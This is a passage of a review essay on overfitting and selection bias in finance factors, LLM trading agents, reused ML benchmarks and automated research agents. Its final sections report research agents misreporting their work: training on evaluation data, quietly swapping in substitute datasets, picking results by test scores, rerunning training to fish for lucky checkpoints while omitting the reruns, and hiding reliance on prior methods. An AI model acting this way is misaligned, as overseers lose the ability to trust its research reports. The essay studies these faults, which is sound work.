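Journal articles offer a way to separate selection from copying because each one has both an end date for its data and a publication date. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff used both dates in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They collected 97 characteristics that, according to published articles, predict which shares will earn higher returns. For each characteristic, they followed a portfolio that bought shares with high predicted returns and bet against those with low predicted returns.

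The portfolios earned 26% less between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on selection bias, since some traders may have learned of a result from an early draft. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, returns fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where copying a strategy is harder.

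Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found a similar fall but weaker signs of copying. They rebuilt 72 published factors and kept the 60 with an original Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. After publication, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average. Of the features known in advance, the year of publication explained 30% of the variation in the fall between factors, and the fall was five percentage points larger for each later year. Three signs of overfitting explained another 15%: the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, and two measures of how much the original result depended on a few shares or observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a factor explained almost nothing more.

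Liu cites this study as evidence that overfitting caused most of the decline. The regression does not support such a strong conclusion, because it explains why some factors fell more than others, not the average fall. If traders copied every factor equally, copying could cause a large average fall without explaining any of the differences. The year of publication is also ambiguous evidence, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, because newer factors may come from more extensive searches, but traders may also copy them faster.

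A strategy's Sharpe ratio can fall by about half on new data even without a huge search. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) model a researcher with a sound strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is between 0.3 and 0.5. Her investment committee accepts only strategies with a backtested Sharpe ratio of at least 0.7. If the backtest falls short, she adjusts the strategy until it passes, and the model treats each adjustment as reversing the strategy's positions in about 5% of its history. The accepted backtests show about twice the Sharpe ratio that the strategies later achieve. The model assumes that adjustments never help on new data, but this assumption has little effect, because an adjustment of that size lowers the true Sharpe ratio by only 10%. Most of the gap arises because the committee's threshold is well above the strategy's true Sharpe ratio.

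### The dispute over published factors

Harvey, Liu and Zhu's conclusion that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false has been strongly disputed. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated the bias in 156 published predictors and found that correcting for it lowers the original returns by only 12%. This is well below McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26% and implies that most of the fall in returns after publication has other causes.

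Chen and Zimmermann's argument rests on how widely t-ratios vary across published factors. If all the factors were worthless and journals accepted those with a t-ratio above 2, most t-ratios would be just above 2, but many are much higher. In Falck and colleagues' reconstruction, a quarter of the 72 factors had t-ratios above 6.2, which a worthless factor with normally distributed returns would reach less than once in a billion tests. No plausible number of unreported trials could produce so many t-ratios that high. Selection can still account for many of the weaker factors, since another quarter had t-ratios below 1.9.

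Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reach a similar conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They studied 153 factors in 93 countries and found that most replicate, including on data that the original studies had not used. Their statistical model starts by assuming that a factor earns nothing, and it uses the results for related factors when estimating each one. Testing many factors can then strengthen the evidence instead of weakening it. For example, if ten ways of identifying cheap shares all work in Japan as well as in the United States, each makes the others more credible. A Bonferroni correction would treat the same ten results only as ten chances to be lucky. However, the ten support each other only if researchers have not hidden other versions that failed.

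Comparing markets with different numbers of shares can exaggerate the fall in a strategy's performance. Falck and colleagues found that Sharpe ratios were about 90% lower abroad than in the original American data. But foreign markets have fewer shares, which leaves less room to diversify and lowers the Sharpe ratio of even a sound factor. After adjusting for this, Falck and colleagues put the fall at 25% to 50%.

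The two sides also disagree about the hurdle for new discoveries. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that a t-ratio of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can survive journal review, compared with Harvey and colleagues' 3.0. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, describes a 2026 working paper by Harvey, Alessio Sancetta and Yuqian Zhao, *What threshold should be applied to tests of factor models?*, as a reassessment of the hurdle given how heavily researchers have now mined the same share data. Between a quarter and a half of Falck and colleagues' 72 factors would fail a hurdle of 3.0. But Falck and colleagues were surprised to find that a factor's original t-ratio only weakly predicted how much of its Sharpe ratio it would later lose.

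Even a strategy that replicates may be hard to profit from. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, confirm that published strategies on average keep a positive alpha, the return beyond what their exposure to the overall market explains. But when they used only data from before publication to decide how much money to put into each strategy, the average alpha was close to zero.

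### Trading systems built on language models

Researchers have recently proposed many trading systems that use large language models, often with very short backtests. FinMem's published test covered six months and five stocks, and TradingAgents' covered three months and three stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* Both systems decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock.

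Li and colleagues first tested FinMem on its original dates, October 2022 to April 2023. The published Sharpe ratio for Tesla shares was 2.68, which was less than two standard errors above zero because the period was so short. Li and colleagues obtained 0.93 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Changed markets cannot explain this gap, since the stock and the dates were the same. The choice of model, the treatment of commissions and random variation between runs could all have contributed.

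Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024 and used fixed rules to choose stocks from historical S&P 500 membership lists, including companies that later disappeared from the market. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding (14.0% a year against 9.9%) with lower volatility, but its average Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). Each measure is an average over separate stocks, so large gains on a few can raise the average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio much. Neither FinAgent nor FinMem had a statistically significant alpha.

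These falls come largely from the choice of test cases. The earlier studies favoured famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which had become famous partly because their shares rose. Correcting for the number of strategies tried would not remove this bias. The language models' training data may also have covered past market events, but that should have improved their results. Both systems ran on models from 2024, so the retest is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

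Missing information makes other published results hard to judge. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, checked 30 studies of trading with language models for the details needed to test the results. Only 14 gave any usable information about trading costs or turnover, and none received full marks for it. Trading costs can erase a strategy's profit. A system that trades a fifth of its portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded loses about 5% a year to costs. Yao and Zheng count 21 studies with a clear test on held-out data, but their study-by-study table rates eight of these as only partly documented. They could establish at least roughly when the simulated trades took place in 26 studies. Without that timing, a reader can't rule out that a backtest bought at a closing price the system needed to see before deciding.

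Yao and Zheng did not record how many versions of each system its developers had tried. Gençay points out that neither their audit nor Li and colleagues' retest corrects for the number of trials behind the original results. The two studies show that many of these backtests are unreliable, but not how much of that comes from repeated testing.

### What live results can settle

Future prices provide a test set that nobody can see in advance and nobody has to collect specially. Finance can therefore test its corrections for overfitting as well as its strategies. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting and three other tests into a score for Minerva, a backtesting platform. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real advantage above a worthless one 98.9% of the time, compared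 with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone.

Santoni and colleagues detected no relationship between the score and later performance on real market data they had set aside (rank correlation 0.013). They note that few of the strategies tested seemed to have any real advantage, and no score can predict which of many worthless strategies will be lucky next. The result is therefore consistent with the correction rightly rejecting bad strategies, but is no evidence that it can pick good ones.

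Live results also take a long time to become informative. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users of one platform funded with real money in early 2026 for language-model agents to trade cryptocurrency over 21 days. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 21 days has a standard error of about 4, far too large to tell a good agent from a bad one. Combining the accounts reduces this error less than combining 3,505 independent accounts would, because they all traded the same 12 tokens.

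A single bank strategy would need about five years of live returns to distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31 from the 1.20 in its backtest by two standard errors. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez could measure the typical fall with an average of 4.6 years of live returns each because they had 215 strategies with fixed rules and known launch dates. Other fields can make the same measurement if they record when each system was final and test many of them on new data.

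## The case from machine learning: reused benchmarks have stayed informative

In 2019, machine learning researchers tested dozens of image classifiers on newly collected data and compared practice scores with final scores in 120 public competitions. They found that reusing the same evaluation data had caused much less overfitting than theory allows.

### How much damage theory permits

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker learns everything from the scores. For a test with 10,000 yes/no cases, a version of it works like this:

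1. Write 1,000 lists of 10,000 random answers.
2. Submit each list and read its score. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.
3. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list that scored 49.3% now scores 50.7%, and the average over all lists rises to 50.4%.
4. On each case, give the answer that most of the 1,000 lists give.

The combined list scores about 60%. Each of the 1,000 lists is right on a given case with probability 0.504, so the right answer leads by 8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 32 votes, and wins about 60% of the time. The combined list's true accuracy is 50%, because on new cases the vote is no better than chance. Picking the best single list would have given a score of only about 51.6%.

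Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would lower the result here to about 57%. They tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for a simulated leaderboard. The attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

The attack succeeds because its last step uses the earlier scores. If someone fixes all k candidates before seeing any score on the n cases, then with probability 1 − δ no score is further from the truth than

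√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

This error hardly grows with k. If candidates may depend on earlier scores, the guaranteed limit on the error rises to roughly √(k/n). The majority vote inflates the score by about √(k/n)/π as long as k is well below n, which is within a constant factor of that limit.

| Trials on 10,000 yes/no cases | Largest error among fixed candidates (95% confidence) | Average inflation from the majority vote |
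|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

The random lists are fixed candidates, so probably none of their 1,000 scores is off by more than 2.3 points. A single adaptive step, the final vote, produces the 10-point error.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares this attack to an ordinary practice, selective ensembling, in which practitioners combine the models that scored well. An autoresearch loop that keeps hundreds of tiny edits, each because it raised the score slightly, could accumulate gains that are due to chance in a similar way.

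### New test sets for old benchmarks

According to Hardt, critics have long argued that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They used CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had used both datasets intensively for almost ten years. The team repeated each dataset's original procedure for collecting and labelling images to get 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran old and new classifiers on both the original and the new images.

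Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point. The drop could have come from researchers fitting their models to the old test images, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap, or from the new images being harder, which they call the distribution gap.

Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. Of the two causes, overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all models, the rankings barely changed, and each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

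Recht and colleagues also showed that small differences in how images are selected can change accuracy substantially. They asked several workers to select the candidate photographs that showed a given object. Their main ImageNet test set matched the original in how often workers had selected its images, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original. When they instead used the photographs that workers selected most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The choice of images can therefore explain an 11.8-point drop without any overfitting.

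The comparison between old and new models is not clear-cut, because harder images naturally lower the accuracy of weak models by more points than that of models near 100%. Recht and colleagues allow for this by converting each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the old method both fell by 0.45, which is what harder images alone would produce. On ImageNet, one of the best models, PNASNet, fell by 0.36, and the much older AlexNet fell by 0.31. If PNASNet had also fallen by 0.31, it would have scored about 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. Either sampling error or about a point of overfitting could explain that difference.

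Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by an equal amount. Ruling this out requires new cases from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### One hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, routinely creates such cases. It splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Contestants don't know which examples are in which part. The split is usually random, so a consistent difference between public and private scores points to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

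In most of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and it was negative as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one did not split its data randomly, one drew its 4,000 or so cases from only seven people, and three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 cases. The competition with the most submissions, over 35,000, had about 250,000 public cases and showed no visible overfitting, even among the top 10% of entries.

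A more sensitive test found some overfitting. In a competition to predict which car insurance customers would buy, the top entries scored about one point higher on the public cases than on the private ones. With roughly 60,000 public and 139,000 private cases, chance would rarely produce a difference above half a point, so contestants had probably overfitted slightly. In general, the top 10% of entries deviated more from what chance would produce than each team's first entry did. Roelofs and colleagues provisionally suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

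Later competitions look much the same. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, with considerable variation in both.

Even when scores are accurate, luck can largely decide which entry wins. Blum and Hardt re-examined a photo-quality prediction competition and compared the top public entry with each of the next nine on the private data. After a Bonferroni correction, the top entry differed significantly from only two of them. An autoresearch loop promotes candidates on small differences, so the difficulty of separating the top entries matters more there than the average accuracy of the scores.

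Kaggle also limits how often contestants may submit, and the 35,000 entries came from many people. The 2019 studies therefore do not directly test what happens when a single agent can query the same evaluation set hundreds of times a night.

### Why reuse did so little damage

Much of the contrast with finance is due to the size of real differences relative to the noise. On 50,000 images, two classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 82% differ by about eight standard errors, even if their errors are independent. A search can find improvements that large relative to the noise without relying on luck. By contrast, the median bank strategy in the previous section had a live Sharpe ratio of 0.31, about one standard error of its backtest.

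Mania and colleagues also found that the candidates resemble one another. Across pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between models. By the √(1 − ρ) rule from the first section, that correlation removes slightly more than a third of the selection bias.

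Similarity between models also limits adaptive overfitting, because near-copies of one model can't be combined to overfit the way independent guesses can. Mania and colleagues prove that with enough similarity, an evaluation set could support the square of the usual number of adaptive trials. They measured the benefit only for candidates fixed in advance, where the set could support about four times as many models. They also found high similarity among the models in two automated searches on CIFAR-10. An agent that rewrites whole programs may produce more varied candidates than those searches did.

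Having more possible answers also makes a test set harder to overfit. A random guess is right half the time in a yes/no task but almost never when there are 1,000 classes, so its score reveals much less about the correct answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least about m times as many queries to inflate a score by the same amount with m classes as with two, as long as the number of queries is not too large.

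A real attacker starts with a decent model, which narrows down the answers. Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet considers only the two labels that an existing model ranks highest for each image. With 5,000 queries on 50,000 images, it inflated accuracy by about three points. The same ratio of queries to cases gives 10 points in the yes/no example, though part of the difference is because the ImageNet model was already right on about 75% of the images. Reuse also seems harmless in two-class tasks, which the number of classes cannot explain.

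Researchers' habits may also limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt note that if people use the evaluation set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one, they learn much less from it than the majority-vote attacker does. A later section covers evaluation systems that enforce this restriction.

### Why a short strategy cannot overfit much

Another explanation is that successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may consult thousands of scores but often ends up with a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed measuring possible overfitting by how much information is needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set.

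The argument uses the formula for fixed candidates. Before anyone looks at the evaluation data, imagine a list of all M messages that could describe a strategy. A fixed procedure turns each message into a model using only the training data. However long and adaptive the search was, the model rebuilt from its message must be one of M models that the evaluation data had no part in choosing. With probability 1 − δ, the error of its score is therefore at most

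√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

This is the description-length bound. A strategy that consists of 20 yes/no choices has about a million possible versions, so its score on 10,000 cases is off by at most 3.0 points with 95% confidence. A strategy would need a description of roughly 280 bits to inflate its score by 10 points, as the majority vote does. The vote has to match thousands of arbitrary answers better than chance, and a short description can't contain enough information about them.

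A short message can still encode a small amount of overfitting. Identifying the luckiest of 100 equally accurate classifiers takes only seven bits, and in the first section's example that choice inflated the score by one point. The description-length argument is therefore more convincing against severe overfitting than against the slight overfitting that leads to false promotions.

### Passing strategies through 32 tokens

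Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation on research agents. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of an earlier search. Bertran and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus model in three roles:

1. An explorer edits a training program, trains models and receives the score of each on an evaluation set. It never sees the evaluation cases.
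2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
3. A reproducer, a fresh agent, receives this description and the training data. It gets no evaluation scores and none of the explorer's code.

The eight tasks were predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling Wikipedia text. The explorers ran for up to several hundred rounds per task. Each time an explorer set a new record, Bertran and colleagues saved a checkpoint, had the compressor describe it and gave the description to a reproducer.

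One description for film reviews specified fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small public language model, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32. Others were packed with abbreviations that only a machine learning specialist could understand. Before the reproducer received the final version of a description, other agents checked it for missing details and tried writing code from it.

The reproducers matched the explorers on 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32 tokens, and on the same number with 64. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues took a language-model strategy with about 30 non-standard choices and shortened its description step by step. Performance stayed steady down to 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the description lost the batch size and two details of the network. The explorers' scores also stayed close to their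 scores on sealed data in all eight tasks, which is more direct evidence that they had not overfitted much.

The standard for a match was lenient. A reproducer passed if its score was within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms, so 89.3% counted as matching 94%. Bertran and colleagues also gave some reproducers an empty description, and these generally did about as well as an explorer's first attempt. They averaged 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on income prediction, which would have passed as matches for the best systems in a related experiment, at 94.3% and 81.9%. The matches on gene data are stronger evidence that the descriptions conveyed the strategy, because reproducers with an empty description scored 62% there and the best system reached 75%.

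The formal guarantee for these descriptions is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token message is about 20 points on 5,000 cases and 6 points on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues call it loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, most of them gibberish, while the compressor uses a small technical vocabulary. The guarantee covers the reproducer's model but not the explorer's.

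### One bit per trial

In a related experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each trial only whether its new model had beaten the previous best. In all eight tasks, explorers with this limited feedback did as well on sealed data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. Evidently, the explorers did not need exact scores to find good strategies.

This design gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 trials and seven improvements, counting the first model as an improvement. About 14 million sequences of yes/no replies can lead to the seventh improvement, which amounts to less than 24 bits of information. With 5,000 cases, the basic bound is 4.7 points. A sharper bound for accuracy scores gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification tasks, and the actual differences from sealed data were between 0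 and 1.9 points. Early and late models often differed by more than these margins, enough to confirm real progress over the whole run, but the margins are too wide to confirm most small improvements individually.

### When agents could read the evaluation cases

If short descriptions cannot carry much information about particular cases, gains from overfitting should disappear when a fresh agent rebuilds the model from such a description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues deliberately made explorers overfit by giving them the evaluation cases and answers and telling them to maximise the evaluation score by any means. On five of the tasks they also used smaller evaluation sets, with only 200 cases for CIFAR-10, and they added wrong labels to two of these sets.

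The explorers soon began training on the evaluation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the evaluation score was, in relative terms, more than 10% better than the sealed score. Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions scored more than 5% worse than the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce the explorer's score therefore identified every case of severe overfitting, with a false alarm rate of 9%.

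This success provides little evidence about milder overfitting. The reproducers had no evaluation data and were instructed to ignore any advice to use it, so they could not repeat the explorers' main trick. A search that had gained one point by luck would pass a test with a 5% tolerance. The test is better at catching an agent that has trained on the answers than at determining whether a small improvement is real.

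The experiment also changed several conditions at once. On the three tasks where the evaluation set kept its size and labels, the explorers still trained on the evaluation data, so access to that data and aggressive instructions were enough to cause the cheating. But Bertran and colleagues never combined small evaluation sets with ordinary score-only access, which would have shown whether an honest agent overfits when it has few cases.

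### How far the evidence extends to research agents

The evaluation sets in the main experiments had at least 5,000 cases. At 94% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 cases is about a third of a point, so even several hundred trials should produce little selection bias. The good record of large benchmarks offers little reassurance for Kim and Park's search over about 5,000 candidates on 592 videos. The 95% bound on the error in that search would be about 10 points even if all the candidates had been fixed in advance.

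Seven of the eight datasets are public and well known, and the eighth is synthetic. A description of 32 tokens can be enough because the reproducer already knows the standard methods for such tasks. In an unfamiliar field, a good strategy might need a much longer description, which would make it harder to tell useful detail from detail that fits only the evaluation cases.

Claude may also have seen some of the evaluation data during its original training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers needed many rounds to improve and the reproducers did worse with very short descriptions. They also banned pretrained models in the ImageNet experiment. They cite the small differences between evaluation and sealed scores too, but for most of the public datasets both sets came from the same published test data, so memorised answers could have raised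 both scores equally. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on data collected after the model's training ended.

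## The case that access and reporting do the damage

Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted little when they saw only scores, but began training on the answers once they could read them. This contrast suggests that, contrary to the usual diagnosis in finance, an honest search adds little error and most of the damage comes from agents that see test data too early or report only part of what they did. If so, correcting for the number of trials would not address the main problem.

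Suppose one agent tests 1,000 image classifiers on the same 10,000 images and reports the best score. If every classifier is really 80% accurate and their errors are independent, luck raises the best score to about 81.3%. A second agent trains a single classifier on the test images and reports 99%. Correcting for the number of trials removes the first agent's extra 1.3 points but leaves the second agent's score unchanged, because it ran only one trial.

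### Four tests on an invented task

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tests two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through fixed stages, from a literature review to a report, while The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments. The study checks for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores (post-hoc selection bias).

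These faults are hard to identify in ordinary research because a researcher may have a good reason to prefer one benchmark or metric. The study therefore uses an invented task, where nobody has a prior reason to prefer one version to another. In this task, a program must learn a hidden rule for classifying strings of coloured shapes.

In the first test, the systems could choose from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. In half the runs, they also saw the best known score on each dataset. The AI Scientist v2 produced 1,000 research ideas when it saw those scores, and 350 of them named a benchmark. Of these choices, 47% came from the easiest level, compared with 18% without the scores, when the choices were spread evenly across the five levels. Agent Laboratory had no preference for easy data, but about 80% of its choices came from the first four datasets on the list, whether or not it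 saw the scores.

To test for leakage, the study flipped 20% or 30% of the validation and test labels at random without telling the systems how many. Random flips are unpredictable, so a program that has not seen the test labels cannot achieve a true accuracy above 80% or 70%, respectively. A reported score well above that limit would suggest leakage.

In 20 runs of each system, the study found no leakage of this kind. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100% in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory also used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another, with less effect on its scores. It disclosed neither change in its papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left such changes out of its papers too.

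A correction for the number of trials would not have ruled out these results. Even with only 500 cases, 97.5% is about 13 standard errors above a ceiling of 70%, far more than luck could produce in any feasible search.

For the third test, the study invented two measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours, and neither is a better measure of success. The study then mislabelled 30% of the most complex test strings by shape or by colour, which lowered one measure more than the other. With the colour noise, for example, a simple baseline program scored 66.6% on the shape measure and 61.6% on the colour measure, and a self-serving system would report only the 66.6%.

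Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended mostly on the order in which its instructions listed them. When the shape measure came first, it reported that measure alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the noise had made it the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the higher one each time, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither and substituted others, such as its training loss. The study found no evidence of intentional misuse of metrics.

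### Choosing the winner after seeing the test scores

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both use a reward function to judge finished experiments and choose which one to develop or report. Agent Laboratory scores each experiment between 0 and 1, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all the candidates and picks one. By then, the system has already run its models on the training, validation and test data, so the reward function can access the test results. Only the validation scores should influence the choice.

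The study measured the influence of the test scores as follows:

1. Each system carried out research projects and logged every experiment. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data.
2. They made a copy of each set of five and reversed the test scores. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, the second-best had the second-worst, and so on.
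3. They showed the original and altered sets to the system's own reward function ten times each, which gave 200 choices per condition.

A reward function that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
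| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original sets, but chose it almost half the time once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory reacted less strongly and still most often chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores.

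Both systems evidently selected for high test scores. One could object that the altered sets are unnatural, since a program that does well on validation data and badly on similar test data probably has a bug, and a careful researcher might also reject it. But a judge avoiding such mismatches should have chosen the third candidate more often, because its test score stayed in the middle after the reversal. That candidate's share barely rose for Agent Laboratory and fell by half for The AI Scientist v2.

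The experiment measures this preference but not how much it inflates the published results. If five programs each have 80% accuracy and make independent errors, choosing the one that scores highest on 10,000 test cases adds only about half a percentage point to its measured accuracy. A long search would add more, especially because both systems start the next experiments from the chosen one.

This fault separates the two diagnoses less cleanly than the swapped datasets do. Once the reward function uses the test scores, the test set becomes another fixed evaluation set, and the finance formulas apply to the winning candidate if the number of candidates is known. Selection and a misleading report together cause the harm, because readers assume the published score comes from a test set that was not used for selection.

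Both systems ran on language models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But the design of both programs exposes the test scores, so a stronger model in either one would still see them. A developer could prevent the problem by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

### How much logs and code help an auditor

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code of any machine-written paper. To test this remedy, the researchers asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each of the four faults in 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model read only the paper in one condition and also received the logs and code in the other.

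| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper only | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. It caught 32% of post-hoc selection, compared with 67% when it had the logs and code. The large gain for data leakage may be partly artificial. The systems had produced no leakage, so the researchers added it by editing the code and logs of existing projects, and the papers may have contained few signs of the change.

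The auditor also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, even when it had all the records. If one submission in ten had a given fault, about 27 of every 35 flags would be false. An editor could use the flags to decide which submissions to check, but not to justify a rejection.

Automated auditors have improved since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often language models detect errors in policy evaluation research. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors, and in July 2026 a version of OpenAI's Codex caught 99% in papers with a single error. These figures don't cover false alarms or errors in machine learning research, but they suggest that the 2025 study understates what a current auditor could do with good records. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also supports giving reviewers more than the paper, because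 it concludes that the AI-based Stanford Agentic Reviewer cannot be trusted in isolation.

### Reruns that the write-ups left out

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can make a machine learning discovery on their own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

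Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued a high score instead of the intended goal, but they can't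 tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

The way the agents picked their results made the inflation worse. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. Suppose an agent reruns a useless method ten times on four datasets, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If the agent reports the run with the best average, luck adds about 0.8 points to that average. If it instead averages the best score on each dataset across runs, luck adds about 1.5 points, and no single model produced the reported average.

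Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed this selection, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues also note. The fall from 35% to 15% includes the adjustment for slower training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reruns alone.

Both agents also exaggerated the novelty of their work. They described their mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods that their own reasoning showed they had used. Epoch later tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It searched the provided code for "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO in its account of the work. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

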